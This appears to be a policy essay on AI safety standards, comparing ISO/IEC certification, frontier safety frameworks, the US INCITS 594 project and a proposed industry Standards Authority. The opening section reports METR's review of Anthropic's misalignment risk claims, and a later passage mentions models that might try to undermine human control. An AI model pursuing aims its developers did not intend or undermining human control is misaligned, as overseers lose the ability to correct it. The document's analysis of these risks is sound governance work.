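METR, a research group that evaluates dangerous AI capabilities, has done a different kind of outside review. Anthropic claimed in its August report that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (models pursuing aims their developers did not intend) was low as of July 2026. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that claim for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to do such harm. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

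METR accepted the company's answer but rejected much of the reasoning behind it. An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor would not normally make this kind of judgment, but would check whether the company carried out its assessment as planned. A thorough auditor might find the whole process in order without ever asking whether the risk was in fact low.

METR's approach has serious weaknesses too. The October reviewers described their work as relatively lightweight and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it made no redactions and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. METR had far more non-public data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. In that review, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk was low but found it plausible that the models had already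 crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had concluded that the company's February report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk from automated research.

METR has been willing to criticise a company in public, but the company decides whether to give it access. With certification, the auditor at least returns every year under fixed rules. Neither of METR's autumn reviews covered biological weapons, so they cannot fill the gap in the example above.

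In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) gives a reason to doubt that SC 42 should simply require certifiers to do what METR does. She argues that the science of auditing is less developed than talk of auditing implies, because companies do not make standardised claims about risk that outsiders can cleanly verify, and nobody has a settled way to measure whether a model would try to undermine human control. METR presented its October verdict as a best guess. Equally competent reviewers could have guessed differently, which makes such a verdict a poor basis for a certificate that is supposed to mean the same thing everywhere.

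### Frontier safety frameworks against ISO's risk standards

Developers' own frontier safety frameworks are much more specific about dangerous abilities than ISO/IEC 42001. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compares the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with ISO 31000 (general risk management), ISO/IEC 23894 and related safety standards, including one for medical devices. It excludes ISO/IEC 42001 because risk is only one part of a management system. The comparison uses published texts, so its findings concern what companies promise and disclose, and a company may do more or less than that in private.

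The standards are abstract and were not written with frontier AI in mind, and ISO reviews them only every five years. ISO 31000 and ISO/IEC 23894 do not explicitly address the reporting of serious incidents, and risk standards rarely include third-party testing. Several frameworks include incident reporting, third-party testing or both. ISO/IEC 42001 does have a control on telling users about incidents, which is one reason not to apply every finding to it. The frameworks also contain practical tools that the standards lack, such as a quick test for early signs of a dangerous ability, which triggers a deeper test if it finds them.

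The frameworks did worse on justification, seldom explaining why a threshold is set where it is. Anthropic, among the most explicit, explained that it had loosely modelled its safety levels on the US government's levels for handling dangerous biological material. The frameworks also do not usually connect thresholds to the severity and likelihood of harm. For instance, it is unclear whether a given tier for cyberattacks represents as much danger as the same tier for biological weapons.

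A simplified calculation, which is not in the comparison, shows why the connection matters. Suppose people make *n* attempts a year to get a model's help with a weapon, the safeguards fail with probability *q*, the help raises an attack's chance of success by *p*, and a successful attack kills *d* people. Expected extra deaths per year are then *n* × *q* × *p* × *d*. A test of the model's abilities gives information mainly about *p*. A developer that sets its threshold on test results alone is making assumptions about *n*, *q* and *d* that readers of its framework cannot see.

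Older industries state the final risk figure. American aviation rules limit catastrophic failures to fewer than one per billion flight hours, or about one in 114,000 years of continuous flying. Engineers can defend this number because they have long records of failures in similar parts. Nobody has comparable records for AI-assisted biological attacks, so an equally precise figure would be falsely reassuring. Developers could still publish a rough range and the assumptions behind it.

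Ziosi and colleagues recommend combining the standards and the frameworks, using the standards for structure and the frameworks for tests and safeguards. That seems right but incomplete. A company would have to explain its threshold, which would make a lax one easier to spot, but it would still choose the threshold itself.

### What nobody yet knows how to standardise

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026), a follow-up literature survey by a larger group, covers the stages of risk management. It sorts the problems into three types: experts disagree, established methods do not fit frontier AI, or people know what to do but fail to do it. The survey does not claim to be exhaustive and proposes no solutions.

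Planning is difficult because a general-purpose model has no single intended use, and most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems. Many developers also judge a model by its marginal risk, the danger it adds compared with some baseline. If the baseline is a competitor's latest model, each release can look harmless while the total danger keeps rising.

When identifying risks, companies focus more on what a model can do than on how people will access it or which tools it will be connected to. Incident databases are of limited help because they depend on voluntary reports and cannot include kinds of disaster that have not happened yet.

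The analysis stage depends heavily on tests, which can understate a model's abilities if testers give it less computing time, fewer attempts or worse tools than later users will have. Outside assessors could catch such mistakes, but the developer often chooses and pays them, defines their task and has the power to block publication. A reassuring result in the biological example might therefore reflect a weak test.

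At the evaluation stage, developers apply their thresholds in different ways and often leave no safety margin, although the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for one. They also tend to judge each risk separately, with no stated method for deciding whether the total risk is acceptable. Outsiders know especially little about how companies decide to use a new model internally.

Mitigation looks more promising in biology, where emerging evidence suggests that developers can keep complex scientific knowledge out of a model by filtering its training data. Filtering works poorly for simpler tendencies such as toxic language. Removing knowledge after training is less reliable than filtering it out beforehand, because determined users can often restore it.

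SC 42 cannot settle the scientific disagreements by vote, and a detailed test for biological risk written today could be obsolete before the final ballot. A standard could better address the failures of implementation by requiring developers to write down misuse scenarios, state a safety margin and record who approved internal use. An auditor could check all of these without deciding how dangerous the model is.

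### Does good process lead to good results?

The best argument for process standards is that they stay relevant when particular tests and safeguards quickly go out of date. A company will always need someone responsible for the decision to release a model, a written reason for it and a way to correct mistakes. Records also let a later investigator or court find out who knew about a danger. The usual criticism is that a company can do all of this and still release a dangerous model.

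Research on ISO 14001, the environmental standard that Cihon used as a precedent, offers a partial test. In *Covenants with Weak Swords* (2005), Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash studied more than 3,000 American facilities that were major sources of air pollution. Certified facilities reduced their emissions more than uncertified ones, even after the researchers adjusted for past emissions and compliance and tried to correct for the fact that facilities choose whether to join. Some of the difference may still come from better managers being more likely to certify.

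Allen Blackman's 2012 study of ISO 14001 in Mexico was less encouraging. It compared certified plants with similar uncertified ones and found no clear reduction in fines from environmental regulators. Plants that regulators had recently fined were more likely to seek certification, which suggests that some wanted to repair their reputation. The two studies don't contradict each other, because they measured different outcomes in countries with different regulators, but together they make it hard to assume that a certificate improves performance everywhere.

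An organisation can pass an ISO audit with a system it adopted mainly for show. Olivier Boiral's *Corporate Greening Through ISO 14001* (2007), a study of nine certified organisations in Canada, describes cases in which the system was largely ceremonial and only loosely connected to daily work. Nine cases are too few to show how common this is.

The comparison with AI is probably too generous to ISO/IEC 42001. American facilities faced regulators, and they also had to report their emissions, which let researchers check the certificates against data. There is no similar public measure of how close a model has come to helping with an attack. If certification did nothing to reduce that risk, people might not find out for years.

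## Attempts to bring safety researchers into standards work

If SC 42's standards don't adequately address dangerous abilities, one remedy is for people who study those abilities to help write the standards. Few were doing so in 2019. Cihon found that, of the leading AI organisations, only Google and Microsoft sat on the American mirror committee and none sat on the British one. He thought AI researchers had the expertise and the money, but lacked current information about the committees and didn't know how to get things done in them.

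The American mirror committee belongs to INCITS, the InterNational Committee for Information Technology Standards, which ANSI accredits. The INCITS participant list from April 2024 has 42 names. Microsoft was still a member, alongside Amazon, Apple, IBM, Nvidia, two universities and five federal bodies. Google was no longer listed, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta were not listed either. The only group concerned mainly with threats to human survival was the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, which had funded Cihon's report. Any of the four missing companies may have joined since, but by then they had already had well over a year after ChatGPT's release to do so.

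### Four ways in

| Route | Who can use it | What it allows | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror committee | People and organisations in one country | Shaping that country's comments and vote | Each country has only one vote |
| Working group | Experts whom a national body appoints | Drafting the text | National bodies can still change or reject it |
| Liaison | International membership associations | Proposing standards, commenting on drafts, nominating experts | No vote |
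| Outside specification | Organisations that JTC 1 has approved as submitters | Putting a finished text to a vote | National bodies must accept it |

The mirror committee is the usual starting point, because the national body behind it also appoints experts to working groups. Any US national materially affected by the standards can join the US committee. In 2019, membership cost several hundred to several thousand dollars a year, depending on the organisation.

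An individual probably has the most influence in the working group, whose members write the drafts that everyone else responds to. Liaison status suits an organization such as the Partnership on AI, a forum that AI companies founded to develop good practice. A liaison organization cannot vote, but it can propose a standard and send experts to draft it, which matters more than a single vote.

The last route lets researchers avoid committee drafting until they have a finished document. By 2019 national bodies had approved more than a hundred standards that outside organisations had submitted to JTC 1. ISO also adopted the C programming language from Bell Laboratories and PDF from Adobe, but both were already in use. A safety practice that most laboratories have never tried would be harder to get through a vote.

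None of these routes is fast. Voting on a recent SC 42 proposal was open for twelve weeks, and the form listed development tracks of 18, 24 or 36 months. A researcher who gave one day a fortnight to a 24-month project would spend about 50 working days on it, which for most people is a bigger burden than the fee.

### Proposals for researchers and government institutes

Two months after Cihon's report, his colleagues tried to interest the American government by answering a request from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) for advice on federal involvement in AI standards. They submitted their response, Center for the Governance of AI (2019), jointly with the Future of Life Institute, Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity and two researchers at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence.

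In their reply, the groups repeated Cihon's argument that the market alone would not supply safety standards for research. They suggested that the government fund academics and start-ups to attend international meetings, and that it signal early which standards it might later require in procurement.

They also offered five ideas for standards:

- certificates that a developer had trained a system to withstand unusual or hostile inputs
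- a scale for how explainable a system is
- a shared vocabulary for explanations in fields such as finance and medicine
- a process standard for safe research and development, close to Cihon's own prototype
- machine-readable declarations, for instance of the side effects a designer had considered

These ideas reflect the research of 2019. None of them would directly test whether a model could help someone make a weapon, which is now a central concern of frontier safety frameworks. A committee that quickly adopted the list might have spent years on other problems.

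By 2024 several governments had set up AI safety institutes with their own technical staff. In *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards*, Fort (2024) proposed and rated three groupings through which the institutes could work on standards.

| Grouping | Responsiveness | Legitimacy | Expertise | Example of a suitable standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The ten countries and the EU that signed the Seoul Declaration on AI | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds for frontier models |
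| The United States and China, perhaps with the other signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents |
| All of SC 42's members | Low | High | Low | Shared methods for interpretability (studying how a model works inside) |

The ratings are Fort's judgements, not measurements, but they imply that a small group of allies should handle the hardest safety question, where to set a threshold, instead of SC 42. The allies could submit their text to SC 42 afterwards. That would be quicker, but countries that had no part in the drafting, especially China, might see little reason to accept the text.

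Within SC 42, the institutes could advise their national bodies and perhaps have a staff member appointed to a working group. Fort hoped this would also reduce the risk of industry capture, because national bodies are generalists that depend on outside advice. If this worked, SC 42's low rating for expertise should improve.

The closest thing to Fort's group of allies is now a network of institutes from nine countries and the EU, which includes Kenya but not Germany, Italy or China. It completed its first guidance on good practice in evaluating AI in July 2026, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). This guidance is useful groundwork, but more modest than the safety thresholds Fort had in mind.

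Some independent safety groups have also taken up standards work. Staff of SaferAI, a French non-profit, and Koen Holtman of the AI Standards Lab co-wrote a paper with Ziosi and others comparing frontier safety frameworks with ISO's risk standards. Such research can show a committee where its texts fall short. Establishing which clauses these groups have changed in SC 42 or JTC 21 is much harder because the drafting is confidential, which is a problem for anyone deciding whether to fund the work.

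### INCITS 594

The most direct attempt so far to write a formal standard for frontier AI began in the United States. In June 2026, ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) invited people from industry, government, universities and civil society to join INCITS project 594, a "Framework for Managing Unique Risks from Frontier AI". The framework is meant to cover the entire risk management process for the most advanced general-purpose systems. ANSI gives advanced cyberattacks and biological threats as examples of the risks.

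The announcement does not say who proposed the project, but it quotes two supporters. Rohit Israni chairs the INCITS committee on AI and runs the company CertientAI. Chris Meserole directs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded. Those companies' joint organisation therefore publicly backs the American mirror committee's main project on frontier risk, even if not all of them sit on the committee. ANSI also announced a July panel on the subject, with Meserole as moderator and speakers from Microsoft, NIST and the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity, one of the groups that had written to NIST in 2019.

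The project was recruiting participants in June, and no later milestone appears to be public. The standard would add something that ISO/IEC 42001 lacks if it specified how developers should justify a threshold or how much safety margin to leave. If it only required them to have a framework, it would add little, because the leading developers already publish one. Three American states have passed laws on such frameworks, according to the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI 2026). Those laws could give the standard some force if regulators chose to cite it.

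The committee responsible for INCITS 594 also prepares the American position in SC 42, so the United States could propose the finished text there as an international project. SC 42's proposal form allows a mature draft to enter at a later stage, which would save some early drafting. The other members would still have to vote for the project and could rewrite the text.

Even if INCITS finished the text in mid-2027 and the United States immediately proposed it as an international standard, a twelve-week vote and the shortest development track would mean publication in early 2029. American companies could follow the national standard in the meantime, but developers elsewhere would have less reason to.

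### What SC 42 is writing itself

SC 42 has three projects of its own on generative AI, and they differ in how much they could help with frontier risks.

ISO/IEC's 2024 proposal for TS 25568, *Guidance on addressing risks in generative AI systems*, is unusually frank about gaps in the committee's existing standards. It says that ISO/IEC 23894 does not list the sources of risk in generative AI or explain in enough detail how to assess likelihood and consequences, and that ISO/IEC 42001 has no controls specific to generative AI. It also says that neither standard makes clear who is responsible for a risk when one company builds a model, another adapts it and a third sells the product.

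The form's first example of a risk is that easy access to knowledge could help untrained people cause harm, including with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. That puts the subject of frontier safety frameworks within an SC 42 project. However, the planned document also covers false answers, copyright, privacy, over-reliance and several other problems, so this risk may get only a few pages. The proposed project leader was an employee of Alibaba, the Chinese technology company. The plan ran to January 2027, and the project will produce guidance that nobody can be certified against.

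Singapore's proposal, ISO/IEC 42119-8, would standardise benchmarking and red teaming so that others can repeat a test and compare results between organisations and countries. SC 42 considered it in April 2026 at a meeting of more than 250 experts in Singapore, according to IDM's *Singapore pushes global GenAI testing benchmark* (2026).

A common testing method would make developers' scores easier to compare. Two equally capable models can get different scores if one is allowed a single attempt at a dangerous task and the other a hundred. A standard could require developers to report the number of attempts, the tools and the computing time, but it would not set the level at which a score is too high. The proposal also builds on earlier work in Singapore that was largely about testing applications for safety and reliability, and methods designed for a customer-service chatbot may not work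 for testing biological weapons risks.

ISO/IEC 26200 sounds the most relevant, since it would cover the evaluation, ethical use and interoperability of large language models. But its scope concentrates on open models and leaves out proprietary ones, including the main models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to ISO/IEC's *Standard Framework for Evaluation, Ethical Use, and Interoperability of Large Language Models* (2025). Voting on the proposal closed in December 2025. If members approved it with that scope, it could help people who build on open models, whose developers often have smaller safety teams, but do almost nothing about the most capable systems.

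### Is committee work worth a safety researcher's time?

The most obvious objection is that standards work is slow, although Fort notes that a committee can revise a standard before the usual five-year review. A standard can also cover only duties that change slowly and leave the tests to more flexible guidance, but it would then exclude the part safety researchers know most about.

Some critics think the science is too young for standards. The Frontier Model Forum's *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* calls the measurement of AI safety "still relatively immature". Cihon anticipated this objection in 2019 and answered that tentative practices are better than a disregard for safety, as long as people do not expect too much of them. His answer works well for voluntary guidance but less well once an auditor issues a certificate, because customers will see the certificate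 and not the caveats.

Cihon argued that joining early would teach researchers how the system works and help them start better projects later, even if the first documents mattered little. A researcher who took that advice in 2019 would have waited seven years for INCITS 594. Some of that delay was bad luck, but that is a long time to spend preparing when the same person could have been doing technical research or advising a government.

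The hardest objection to answer is that companies could end up writing their own rules. ARI wants any federal law to keep developers from setting safety standards alone, and its blueprint would have a regulator set them. Borak (2026), in *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI*, reported that Google DeepMind and Anthropic have argued in a European debate that industry practices developed alongside government oversight could keep up with the technology and prevent a race to the bottom.

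Both sides accept that much of the expertise is inside the companies, but they differ over who should make the final decisions. Safety researchers on a committee can challenge a weak clause and put technical reasons on record, but they can't outvote a majority of companies, and determined opponents can use consensus procedures to delay a strict clause. In SC 42, other countries can also object, which protects more against one nation's industry than against an industry that makes the same argument in every national body.

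### Working outside ISO

The largest American developers have been planning a faster alternative. On 15 September 2026 OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027, without government oversight. Its provisional name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. No launch had been reported by early December.

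The Authority's planned functions go well beyond anything SC 42 has attempted. According to 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, it would support outside testing of models before release, set rules for reporting safety incidents, specify how companies should carry out their voluntary commitments and accredit auditors. The planners had not decided whether it should also run its own tests, which could duplicate the work of a US government centre.

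It might also bring safety researchers closer to the drafting than SC 42 has. Possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and Paul Christiano, an adviser to the government centre. The planners had not yet approached everyone on their list, so the names mainly indicate the kind of adviser they wanted.

The companies modelled the plan on FINRA, the self-regulatory body for American brokers. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because brokers generally have to join FINRA by law and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it. The AI companies had first wanted federal oversight too, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support in the Trump administration (Stan 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). Meta's Mark Zuckerberg reportedly advised the president against the idea (Gold 2026, *Top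 AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). Nobody has described what enforcement powers the proposed self-regulator would have.

Membership is another difficulty, because the planners did not expect the first round of assessments to include Meta or many developers of open models. The Authority's standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough. Some people in the industry feared that the rules would keep out competitors, especially open-source developers. A strict standard could do so unintentionally, because three large companies can afford testing that a small one can't. SC 42 is slower, but it at least lets a rival company argue its case through a national body.

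On 12 October 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute set out a plan to work with developers on technical practices "that could later inform formal technical standards" (*Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, 2026). The plan lists the practices the institute considers most urgent, partly because risks now appear during development as well as after release. It is an early step, and the institute says it does not seek to impose requirements.

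This order of work has an advantage over starting in SC 42. The institute has spent three years testing frontier models, so it can try a practice with several developers, drop it if it fails and offer a committee only what has worked. It could then advise the British national body in the way Fort suggested. Companies would also find it harder to dismiss a practice they had already used.

The weakness is that the institute has no legal power to make companies share their models and depends on their goodwill (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, 2026). In November a committee of MPs listed this among ten gaps in Britain's approach (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, *Guardrails for growth*, 2026). Unless Parliament closes that gap, a developer that dislikes a proposed practice can refuse to supply the model the institute would test it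 on.
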